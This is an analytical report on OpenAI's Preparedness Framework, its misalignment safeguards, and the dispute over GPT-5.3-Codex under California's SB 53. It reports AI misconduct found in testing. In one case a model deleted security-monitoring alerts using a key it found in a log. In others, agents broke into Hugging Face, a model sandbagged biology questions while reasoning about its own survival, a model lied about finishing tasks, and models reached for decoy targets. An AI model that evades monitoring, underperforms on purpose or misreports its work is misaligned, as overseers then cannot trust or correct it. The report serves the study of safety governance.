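# Safeguards against misaligned models in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and safeguards reports

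## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and its release decisions

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for deciding which dangerous capabilities to track in its AI models and which protections it needs before releasing a model that has them. OpenAI published the first version, a beta, in December 2023 and replaced it with version 2 on 15 April 2025. It applied version 2 to ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 in 2025 and to its Astra models in 2026.

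OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harms, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A coding agent that wipes a customer's files falls far below that threshold, though OpenAI has other safety work for such harms. A model could therefore mislead its users every day without triggering anything in the framework, as long as it lacked the capabilities to cause severe harm.

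### Categories and thresholds

Version 2 of the framework has three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tests its models in these areas before release and prepares safeguards in advance. A capability can be tracked only if it creates a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, new (people could not already cause it without frontier AI), and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

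Each Tracked Category has two thresholds. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by existing routes, and it then needs safeguards before deployment. A model reaches Critical if it opens a new kind of route to severe harm with no ready precedent, and it then needs safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

| Tracked Category | High | Critical |
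|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives someone with only basic training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or plans and executes novel attacks from a high-level goal alone |
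| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, against a 2024 baseline | Automates AI research fully, for instance by producing a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

Both thresholds depend on what a model can do, regardless of its inclinations, so an aligned model and a misaligned one with the same capabilities belong at the same level.

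The framework addresses a model's inclinations in a second list, the Research Categories. OpenAI studies these capabilities but has not yet set thresholds for them, either because it cannot measure them rigorously or because they do no direct harm and could only weaken the safeguards against something else. Long-range Autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions sufficient for a High-level harm, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. Sandbagging means behaving differently in an evaluation than in real use, so that the evaluation gives a misleading result. Undermining Safeguards covers deceiving overseers, colluding with the models that are supposed to do the monitoring, or planting weaknesses in safety code. Autonomous Replication and Adaptation is the ability to survive, copy oneself, resist shutdown and gather resources. These four categories cover most of what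 would make a disobedient model dangerous, and none of them has thresholds. The fifth category, Nuclear and Radiological, has little to do with a model acting on its own.

### Malicious users and misaligned models

In section 4.1, OpenAI considers safeguards separately for "a malicious user, who can leverage the model to cause the severe harm" and for "a misaligned model, which autonomously causes the harm".

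Appendix C.1 of the Preparedness Framework describes safeguards against misuse, in which a model does what a malicious user wants. For example, a terrorist might ask a model to debug a step in making a pathogen, and the model might help. These safeguards act on the user or the request by training the model to refuse, filtering what people ask, banning accounts, and checking identities.

A misaligned model pursues ends that its developers or users did not intend, possibly by deception or by evading oversight. In one case in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a follow-up experiment in which researchers added decoy targets to the security infrastructure surrounding the hardest ExploitGym tasks, to learn whether a model would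 attack the decoys instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, then one of OpenAI's leading models, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of the tests, while its successor, Astra, never did. OpenAI ran these tests with the production safeguards off, so the 56% figure does not show how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. OpenAI later added a note to Astra's system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

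The model in that experiment was assigned to develop exploits, and nobody asked it to attack the infrastructure. A filter for users with bad intentions would therefore have found none. Protection has to come from misalignment safeguards, which Appendix C.2 of the Preparedness Framework describes, such as evidence about how the model behaves, monitoring of its actions, or limits on what it can access.

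Safeguards against misuse and safeguards against misaligned models overlap more than section 4.1 suggests. Appendix C.2 also covers a model that does harm on its own because an adversary has subverted it, which seems to include an agent hijacked by hidden instructions on a web page. OpenAI also acknowledges that some misuse safeguards, including refusals and usage monitoring, may also restrain a misaligned model.

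### From testing to release

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 as a family of models. This section uses gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons at length before it answers, as an example of the process. Version 2 of the framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to deploy externally, so it clearly applied.

OpenAI first runs automated tests, which it calls Scalable Evaluations, and sets in advance the score that would suggest a model has reached a threshold. The biology tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the idea to the release of the agent, and include questions on troubleshooting laboratory work. To estimate what a determined attacker could get out of the model, testers use a version that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best supporting software they have. OpenAI still regards the result as a lower bound, since someone may find a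 better way to draw out the capability after the model's release.

The results go into a Capabilities Report, an internal document for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of OpenAI leaders from across the company. The SAG can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", such as expert attempts to break the model or a laboratory study by an outside party. Test scores inform the SAG's conclusion but don't determine it. OpenAI writes in the GPT-5 system card that it lacked definitive evidence that gpt-5-thinking had crossed the High threshold in the biological and chemical category, but decided to treat the model as High anyway, as it had done with ChatGPT agent the month before. A precautionary rating makes the corresponding safeguards mandatory, just as a confirmed rating does.

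The next job is choosing the safeguards. Staff identify the plausible ways in which the severe harm could come about in this particular deployment. For each of those they name safeguards that would address it, and for each safeguard they pick a way to measure how well it works and a level that it has to reach. All this goes into a second internal document, the Safeguards Report. According to section 4.2 of the framework, it should contain:

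1. the ways in which a risk of severe harm could come about in the given deployment, each matched to the safeguards and security controls that address it;
2. details of how effective those safeguards are;
3. an assessment of the risk of severe harm that remains;
4. any notable limitations of the information in the report.

The report has to match a misaligned model to specific safeguards under the first item if it is one of the plausible routes to harm. The second and third items then call for test results on those safeguards and a judgement of the remaining risk. If the report leaves that route out of the first item, no later item requires the report to consider it.

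The SAG reads both reports and recommends whether to deploy. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision, and a committee of the board can review it. The framework requires throughout that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it does not define that phrase numerically.

The public document is the system card, which OpenAI releases along with the model. For major deployments, OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its testing, the capability results for each Tracked Category and its reasons for deploying. If the model is beyond a High threshold, OpenAI also publishes information about the safeguards. It reserves the right to redact or summarize, for example to protect intellectual property or safety. The published account can be very short. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026, it reported the outcome in three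 sentences of the new card. The model was High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, it was below High in self-improvement, and its safeguards were the same as in the previous card. Under version 2 of the framework, OpenAI can reuse safeguards this way, because it expects most deployments to need few new ones.

Outsiders therefore read only summaries of Safeguards Reports. If a system card has no argument about misalignment, the internal report may still contain one, but outsiders cannot check whether it does.

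### The 2023 beta

The first version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), had four risk categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. Each had four levels of risk, from low to critical. OpenAI was to score a model with the same evaluations before and after applying its protections. It could deploy the model only if the score after protections was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that score was high or lower.

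The beta's rules address misalignment in one sentence, at the end of a passage on restricting development. For a model whose risk before protections is "critical", OpenAI required dependable evidence of alignment, meaning that the model would not start tasks at that level of risk without an explicit instruction. This is a serious requirement, but it applies only at the critical level, and the beta requires no evidence of alignment for a model at high risk. The beta also does not specify what would count as dependable evidence or who would judge it.

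The earlier scoring method was to rerun capability tests on a model with its safeguards in place. This can show whether the safeguards stop people from getting dangerous help, but it reveals little about whether the model would start something dangerous unasked, or whether a monitor would catch it in time. In version 2, OpenAI calls this approach flawed and replaces it with an assessment of each safeguard. Version 2 also adds an appendix on misalignment safeguards.

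Not every change increased attention to misalignment. The beta's model autonomy category had its own risk levels, and the critical level included a model that could survive and replicate in the wild or steal its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Version 2 split up that category. Self-improvement stayed on the tracked list, while Long-range Autonomy and Autonomous Replication and Adaptation became Research Categories and lost their thresholds. OpenAI explained that its accounts of how those two could lead to severe harm were not yet mature enough.

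Press coverage at the time focused on release limits. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models if it took appropriate steps to reduce the danger, having previously refused to go above "medium". This overstates the change, because the old limit applied to a model's score after safeguards. OpenAI could already release a model that was dangerous without safeguards if they lowered its score enough. Fortune also reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Version 2 does let OpenAI adjust its safeguards when a competitor deploys a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It may do so only if the adjustment does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, OpenAI publicly acknowledges it, and OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the competitor's.

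### The models and their dates

Version 2 has no detailed standard for Critical models. Its guideline in all three Tracked Categories is to halt further development until OpenAI has specified what safeguards that level would require. OpenAI expected to update the document before any of its models reached that level. On 7 August 2026, before it had done so, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, which was still in development. Eleven days later, news emerged that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, linked the rewrite to Astra's approach to the threshold. The two levels remained in use after the rewrite was announced. In November 2026, OpenAI gave another new model the Critical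 rating, as CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported.

Four releases, or groups of releases, matter most for misalignment safeguards:

- July 2025: ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and runs code for its user, and which OpenAI treated as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution.
- August 2025: GPT-5, whose reasoning model got the same precautionary rating.
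- February 2026: GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity.
- From September 2026: the Astra models, the first of which OpenAI designated Critical in cybersecurity on 1 September and released two days later as GPT-6 Astra.

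## When the framework requires safeguards against misalignment

Of the three High thresholds in the Preparedness Framework, only cybersecurity requires safeguards against a misaligned model, and only for large-scale use of the model inside OpenAI. This requirement is in the table of Tracked Categories, which lists the safeguards for each threshold. Section 4.1 presents malicious users and misaligned models side by side, which can give the impression that any High rating requires misalignment safeguards.

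### Requirements at each High threshold

| High capability in | Security controls | Misuse safeguards | Misalignment safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Required | Required before external deployment | None listed |
| Cybersecurity | Required | Required for external deployment | Required for large-scale internal deployment |
| AI self-improvement | Required | None listed | None listed |

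Security controls protect the model and OpenAI's systems against theft and intrusion, for example by restricting access and constantly reviewing security logs. They may also hinder a misaligned model, but OpenAI describes them mainly as a defence against outside attackers and insiders.

The rows differ because OpenAI associates a different harm with each threshold. In biology and chemistry, the harm is an increase in terrorist attacks with known kinds of weapons. A person carries out the attack and the model only helps, so misuse safeguards are the natural response.

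OpenAI describes two harms in cybersecurity. The first is that attackers could automate existing kinds of attack and launch many more of them, which again calls for misuse safeguards. The second comes from the model itself, because a model that is good at breaking into computers may also be good at breaking out of a sandbox (the isolated environment in which an agent runs) or disabling the software that monitors it. OpenAI warns that such a model, "in conjunction with" Long-range Autonomy, could compromise the company's ability to track and reduce every other risk. If a model can tamper with the monitoring, OpenAI can't trust what it learns from it.

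The self-improvement row is harder to defend. OpenAI treats High capability in this category as a milestone on the way to Critical, a sign that it should already have made large investments in safety research and security. It names no specific harm at High for misuse or misalignment safeguards to address. Yet a model that works like a mid-career research engineer would presumably work inside OpenAI on code that trains and tests other models. Few positions would give a misaligned model a better opportunity to plant weaknesses in safety code. The framework's introduction says that self-improvement could create new challenges for human control of AI systems, but the framework requires only security controls at High.

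In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman (2025) welcomed OpenAI's new attention to misalignment during internal deployment but worried about where it had set the thresholds, especially for cybersecurity. Cybersecurity is the only category that triggers misalignment safeguards, so if its threshold is too high, those safeguards will also be required too late.

By the table's wording, that requirement depends on large-scale internal use, whether or not OpenAI releases the model. OpenAI could therefore sell a High cybersecurity model to millions of customers with only misuse safeguards and security controls, provided that its own staff made little use of it. The framework does not define "large-scale", so OpenAI decides when internal use is large enough to count.

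### Provisions that reach further

Three other parts of the framework could extend misalignment safeguards to models that are High in biology or self-improvement.

The procedure for choosing safeguards in section 4.1 covers both malicious users and misaligned models, and it applies at every threshold, with no exception for biology. Appendix C.2 also seems to apply beyond cybersecurity. OpenAI writes there that "several" of the Tracked Category capabilities pose risks when a model can cause severe harm autonomously, and it offers the appendix's examples for High capability in any Tracked Category.

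The Long-range Autonomy entry in a separate table of Research Categories is more specific. If a model has this ability and is also High or Critical in any Tracked Category, the listed response is to require a "misalignment" safeguards report. The combination matters more than either ability alone, in biology as much as in cybersecurity. A model that knows how to do something dangerous probably needs a human to direct it if it loses track of its plan after an hour, but may not if it can keep going for days.

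But this entry is in a column headed "Potential response". OpenAI adds there that, as the category matures, it will decide how Long-range Autonomy should influence its governance, including what safeguards to require for internal and external deployment. For Research Categories, OpenAI firmly commits only to developing the threat models, improving the measurements and sharing summaries of the findings where feasible. Long-range Autonomy also has no threshold or prescribed test, so it is unclear what evidence would trigger the response.

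The entry for Undermining Safeguards covers models that are High or Critical in a Tracked Category. If OpenAI discovers that such a model has the ability or tendency to undermine safeguards, the argument that the model's safeguards are sufficient has to hold up despite that discovery.

If testers find that a model can persuade the AI monitoring it to ignore a forbidden action, OpenAI could no longer rely on the monitor's scores against ordinary users to argue that its safeguards work. It might need a monitor that the model cannot communicate with, or a human who approves each risky step. The entry doesn't require a separate report on misalignment, but it raises the standard for any existing Safeguards Report. This could include a report written entirely about misuse, since the same monitor may also stop a terrorist from getting an answer.

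Both entries are under the "potential" heading, so neither is as firm as the cybersecurity requirement. The framework is clearer about Critical models. For models that have reached Critical capability or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it, Section 4.4 requires the company's approach to withstand both malicious actors and misalignment. This requirement doesn't depend on the model's autonomy and isn't limited to one category.

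### ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 under two readings

OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent and GPT-5's reasoning model as High only in biology and chemistry. Whether the framework required misalignment safeguards for them depends on how much weight one gives the general procedure in section 4.1 relative to the specific table of Tracked Categories.

On a narrow reading, the table is the complete list. On that reading, OpenAI needed misuse safeguards and security controls for both models, and its Safeguards Reports had to explain how it would stop people with basic training from getting help with a biological weapon, but did not have to discuss misaligned models. The wording of section 4.1 partly supports this reading. The procedure starts from the harm "associated" with the threshold, and for High biological capability that harm is terrorism by non-state actors. The term "non-state actor" does not normally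 include a model acting on its own.

On a broad reading, section 4.1 adds a duty for every High model. The Safeguards Report for ChatGPT agent would then have to address whether the agent, which can browse the web and run code, might itself contribute to a biological attack that no user had asked for. OpenAI could either explain why this was not a plausible route to severe harm or cover it in the report like any other route.

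Satisfying the broad reading might not take much work, since it requires an argument but not necessarily new technology. Appendix C.2 lists five claims that OpenAI could make about a misaligned model, and one is that the model cannot carry out such tasks autonomously. Good evidence for this claim could be enough for a biological threat, which requires laboratory work and materials as well as knowledge.

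| | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse safeguards and security controls | Required | Required |
| Misaligned model in the Safeguards Report | Optional | Must be considered, then dismissed with reasons or matched to safeguards |
| Separate "misalignment" report | Only a potential response, if the model has Long-range Autonomy | The same |
| A Safeguards Report with no discussion of misalignment | Complies | Leaves a gap |

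The two readings can be partly reconciled. Section 4.1 describes what OpenAI considers, while the table lists what it must have in place. A sensible combined reading is that OpenAI must consider misaligned models whenever a model is High, but must build safeguards against them only where the table requires them or the analysis finds a plausible threat. This fits the text better than a reading that gives the two-part discussion in section 4.1 no effect. But it is an interpretation, and OpenAI could reasonably reply that a specific table outweighs a general description of its process.

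OpenAI later revised its view of GPT-5, concluding in an appendix added on 17 March 2026 to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) that the model had not reached the biological threshold. It relied on a randomized trial in which novices attempted virology tasks in a physical laboratory. Of those with access to AI models, 5.2% completed a workflow for building a virus from genetic material, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. A pooled estimate across tasks favoured the AI group by a factor of about 1.4, but the credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the trial is compatible with no benefit or a substantial one.

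This doesn't cancel the requirements that applied in August 2025, when OpenAI chose to treat the model as High.

### GPT-5.3-Codex becomes High in cybersecurity

The cybersecurity requirement had no practical effect until a model reached that threshold. In November 2025, OpenAI rated its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High in cybersecurity, but wrote in the model's system card that it expected models to cross the threshold soon. On 5 February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

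OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains the rating. OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently enough to do damage at scale or avoid discovery. It tested each skill with a benchmark. Capture-the-flag challenges require the model to exploit a program to find a hidden string. CVE-Bench tests whether the model can repeatedly find and exploit real flaws in web applications. Cyber Range requires it to carry out whole attacks on an emulated network.

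GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three tests. It matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on capture-the-flag challenges and scored slightly higher on CVE-Bench (90% against 87%). It improved most on Cyber Range, completing 12 of 15 scenarios (80%), up from 53%. OpenAI regards high scores on these tests as necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, because the emulated networks lack the active defences and clutter of real ones. OpenAI rated the model High because it could not rule out that the model had the capability.

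One Cyber Range result is relevant to the danger that OpenAI associates with misaligned models. The model had to move to another machine without setting off too many alarms. It set off too many, then found a key in a log, used it to enter the security monitoring system, deleted the alerts and completed the task. After OpenAI fixed this vulnerability, the model kept trying similar methods without success. The result is evidence that the model could sometimes disable monitoring, which is half of the scenario in the framework's table. It is not evidence of hostile intentions, because the model had been instructed to attack the network.

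The evidence on the other half, Long-range Autonomy, was mixed. In the card's discussion of Cyber Range, OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, observed the model making progress on hard cybersecurity tasks for tens of hours, with new findings even after 50 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). But the security lab Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, a test of planning and carrying out attacks in several stages. In Irregular's other tests, the model sometimes asked for hints or gave up, against instructions, and the testers had to restart it. Needing restarts makes the model less autonomous, though an attacker or another program could also restart it.

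OpenAI discusses misalignment near the end of its account of cybersecurity safeguards, where it says that its work in this area had focused mainly on misuse. It acknowledges that High cybersecurity capability can remove a key obstacle to a model copying itself out of the company or sabotaging research, if the model also has other capabilities such as Long-range Autonomy. It says it had no evidence so far that GPT-5.3-Codex had that autonomy or a tendency towards such behaviour.

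OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests or threshold for Long-range Autonomy and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, which measures how well a model completes tasks on the command line. It also admitted that, although it was already monitoring internal use of its coding models, it did so only after the fact and so could not prevent harm well enough for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment. It did regard the monitoring as a sign that the model had a low propensity for misalignment.

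Further evidence from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, only partly favours OpenAI. Apollo found low rates of covert deception, but it also found cases in which the model deliberately underperformed on questions about biology or chemistry, sometimes reasoning about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. On tests of sabotage, the model averaged 0.88 out of 1 on its best of ten attempts, up from 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Apollo had told the model to commit sabotage, and the tasks were short and ran in a sandbox, so the score is little guide to whether the model would succeed undetected at a real company. Apollo nonetheless noted that the gains might reduce confidence in safety arguments that rest mainly on a model's inability to do harm. OpenAI's argument about autonomy rested largely on that inability.

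At the end of the same discussion, OpenAI wrote that it had recently realized the framework's wording was ambiguous and could be read as requiring misalignment safeguards for any internal deployment of a High cybersecurity model. It said it had meant to require them only when the capability occurs "in conjunction with" Long-range Autonomy, and it promised to make this more explicit in future versions.

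### The complaint under California law

Five days after the release, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of rating the model High in cybersecurity without putting the required misalignment safeguards in place. The Midas Project tracks whether AI companies keep their safety commitments.

This dispute is about more than a voluntary policy because California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. The law requires large AI developers to publish and follow frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, which it defines as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. It also bars developers from making misleading statements about whether they comply with their frameworks. The state's attorney general can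 seek civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

The law lets a company decide most of what its framework says. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Nolan that this made the apparent violation embarrassing, because a company only has to adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it and change it openly when necessary. The wording of the plan is therefore unusually important. If OpenAI had written the autonomy condition into its framework before the release, the complaint would have had little basis.

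OpenAI replied that it was confident in its compliance. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had completed the full testing and governance process and had not demonstrated Long-range Autonomy, based on proxy evaluations and the judgement of internal experts, including the SAG. On OpenAI's interpretation, the misalignment safeguards were unnecessary because the model had not demonstrated that capability.

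The critics disputed both steps. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, thought OpenAI was calling its criteria unclear instead of admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. He wrote of the relevant documents that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher, whose article presents the Midas Project's own findings, reports that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reached the same conclusion.

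The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI could not definitively show that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the relevant autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped international benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That result is suggestive, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had Long-range Autonomy in the framework's sense, because a model could lead every benchmark for long software tasks and still be unable to carry out a severe cyberattack without direction.

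### Whether the wording supports OpenAI

The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the framework's table as part of the description of the harm. The next column, which lists the safeguards, requires misalignment safeguards meeting the High standard "for large-scale internal deployment". That requirement contains no condition about autonomy.

The requirement limits the duty with a condition about scale but has no condition about Long-range Autonomy, which would have taken only a few words to add. This omission counts against OpenAI's reading.

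In the table of Research Categories, a misalignment safeguards report is already the potential response to a model that combines Long-range Autonomy with High capability in any Tracked Category. On OpenAI's reading, the cybersecurity requirement covers a situation that this entry also covers, and mainly makes the response mandatory and adds actual safeguards to the report. On the critics' reading, the two provisions clearly serve different purposes, because High cybersecurity capability is enough by itself to trigger a response, since it threatens the monitoring, while High capability in the other categories does so only when combined with autonomy.

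OpenAI has a reasonable argument that a model without Long-range Autonomy doesn't need safeguards against misalignment in the cybersecurity category. The framework requires safeguards in order to minimize an associated harm, and the only harm by a misaligned model in the cybersecurity row involves Long-range Autonomy. If a model lacks that ability, the harm cannot occur as described, so safeguards against it would serve no purpose.

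The weak point is the phrase "ruled out", because Appendix C.2 already provides for a model too limited to act alone. Its example of suitable evidence is Long-range Autonomy evaluations showing that the model cannot act as the threat model describes. OpenAI could therefore have accepted the critics' reading and still complied without new monitors, by making this case in a Safeguards Report. The appendix's examples are illustrative, so other evidence might have been enough. But OpenAI had acknowledged that it had no robust evaluations of this ability, which makes the case hard to establish.

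Critics read the framework as requiring OpenAI either to show that the model lacks dangerous autonomy or to protect against it. OpenAI reads it as requiring safeguards only once the model has that autonomy, and in practice the company treated a lack of evidence of autonomy as a reason to proceed. For cybersecurity, however, it rated the model's capability High because it could not rule that level out. If it had applied the same caution to autonomy, it would probably have needed misalignment safeguards even under its own reading.

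The requirement covers only large-scale internal deployment, so OpenAI could have argued that its own use of GPT-5.3-Codex was too small to count. It does not seem to have done so, and the model's system card makes the argument difficult. In the card, OpenAI names the model as one it had deployed internally and describes a large-scale monitoring system that covers all internal use of its coding agent, Codex, through standard software.

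The critics' reading fits the wording better. A reader who looks up what a High cybersecurity model needs would find an unconditional requirement. The claim of ambiguity has some basis, because a reader who takes the two columns together can see how the condition in one might also apply to the other. OpenAI may well have meant something narrower in April 2025, but it published that meaning only on the day it released the first model to which the requirement applied.

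None of this shows that GPT-5.3-Codex was dangerous to use inside OpenAI. It also doesn't show that OpenAI breached SB 53, since a court might give some weight to a company's own explanation of its policy. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to settle such a question before a model ships.

### How OpenAI treated later models

OpenAI kept its interpretation for the next two models. It treated GPT-5.4 Thinking, released on 5 March 2026, as High in cybersecurity. In the card, OpenAI again wrote that it had no evidence of the relevant misalignment or Long-range Autonomy and cited TerminalBench. It added a new reason, which was that it had seen limited coherence and a limited capacity to sustain a goal while monitoring models of similar ability at work inside the company. This is better evidence than a benchmark because it comes from the setting in which the harm would occur,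 but OpenAI gave no figures for it. The section did not repeat the note about ambiguous wording.

In an external evaluation, Irregular reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking solved 5 of 11 CyScenarioBench challenges, while GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none. Irregular interpreted this as greater ability to plan and recover over long operations. The model was still far from reliable, with an average success rate of 11%. Without a threshold for Long-range Autonomy, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much higher such a score would have to be to change the company's conclusion.

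OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) shortens the discussion to one paragraph. The model was High in cybersecurity but below Critical, and OpenAI still reported no evidence of the autonomy or the misalignment needed for a model to escape or sabotage research. This time it had also compared the model directly with GPT-5.4 Thinking. It took the beginnings of real coding sessions from inside the company, had each model continue them in a simulation, and used an automated monitor to rate any misconduct from 0 to 4.

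GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several categories. For instance, it ignored limits that users had set on code changes. Nearly all of this misalignment was minor, and both models reached level 3 in only 0.01% of cases and never reached level 4. Apollo found a larger problem in one of its own tests, in which GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. Lying about a task is much less serious than sabotaging a laboratory, and Apollo did not find substantially elevated risk of catastrophic harm. These results are evidence about the model's inclinations, but they do not establish whether it could sustain a harmful plan, which is the question OpenAI's interpretation depended on.

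The cards for GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 each had a section titled "Misalignment risks and internal deployment". The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, has no such heading, although all three GPT-5.6 models were High in cybersecurity. It instead lists updates on two Research Categories: Sandbagging, with tests by Apollo, and Undermining Safeguards, with tests of alignment and monitorability by the UK AI Security Institute. In the introduction, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended in coding tasks, though the rates remained low.

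The emphasis on Undermining Safeguards is a sensible development, because a model that is good at defeating oversight weakens every argument that relies on monitors. A judgement about Long-range Autonomy is still needed, because it determines whether OpenAI's own reading of the cybersecurity requirement applies.

The dispute resumed that same month, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts were again questioning whether the company had put the required misalignment safeguards in place. In August, OpenAI announced a rewrite of the framework that would go much further than the clarification it had promised in February. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the rewrite would bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment. By then, the argument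 over "in conjunction with" also mattered less for OpenAI's most capable models, because Astra might be rated Critical and section 4.4 requires protection against misalignment at that level whether or not a model has shown Long-range Autonomy.

### California's response

The California attorney general's office told Nolan in February 2026 that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI transparency and safety, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. As of December 2026, that is the office's last known statement on the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint, and it does not show whether the office examined OpenAI's interpretation or accepted it.

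OpenAI has since published a separate document about its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI (2026) introduced it on 28 May to explain how its practices align with SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* treats loss of control as a separate risk. Its definition includes a model evading its developer's controls, and autonomous conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The definition therefore covers much of what the Preparedness Framework handles through misalignment safeguards, but it does not include cybersecurity capability.

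In August, a multistate letter on the letterhead of the Iowa Attorney General (2026) criticized OpenAI over the July incident for failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites reporting by Politico that the break-in fell outside the disclosure and enforcement rules of California's SB 53. OpenAI disclosed the break-in anyway, and in August it asked California to strengthen the law.

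## The five claims that could show the risk is low enough

When the Preparedness Framework requires misalignment safeguards, OpenAI has to show that they leave little enough risk of severe harm. In Appendix C.2, OpenAI lists five claims that it could use to show this:

- Lack of Autonomous Capability: the model can't carry out the harm on its own.
- Value Alignment: the model applies human values in new situations, even without instructions, and shows very few signs of deception or scheming.
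- Instruction Alignment: the model understands and follows instructions, including vague ones, and the instructions rule out the paths to severe harm.
- Reliable and Robust System Oversight: people and other AI systems detect harmful actions and stop them.
- System Architecture: the model lacks the access it would need to do the harm, or can't keep running long enough.

### How the claims combine

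OpenAI has to show that one or more of the five claims sufficiently addresses each "plausible known" route to severe harm.

Suppose a company uses a coding agent to maintain its safety software, and staff think of two ways the agent could contribute to severe harm. It could copy its own weights to an outside server, or it could plant a flaw in the program that monitors other models. Cutting off the agent's internet access might prevent the copying, but it wouldn't prevent the flaw, because the agent's job is to edit that program. The company would need a different claim for the flaw, perhaps that reviewers would find it before anyone ran the code.

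In practice, OpenAI now combines several kinds of protection. In August 2026, it described monitoring, alignment and security as safeguards that reinforce one another. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* described a similar combination of alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. Neither list includes an argument that the model is too limited to act alone.

Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* to the method of listing plausible routes and dealing with each in turn. The method can work for models whose behavior people can anticipate, but a model smarter than its overseers may find a route that nobody listed. The Hugging Face break-in suggests that a company can go wrong well before its models are that smart. According to Constantin, OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped, and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company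 had underestimated the model's abilities.

Mowshowitz also thought that dividing the dangers into malicious users and misaligned models left out honest mistakes and problems that arise among several agents. OpenAI has since begun to test how its agents treat one another. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in the ExploitGym decoy tests, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning included speculation about other agents and the possibility of contacting them in 43% of sampled attempts, compared with under 4% for Astra.

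### Lack of Autonomous Capability

This claim is about what the model can do, so it needs no safeguard, and OpenAI would test it with Long-range Autonomy evaluations. But the claim requires an upper bound on the model's ability, and OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound.

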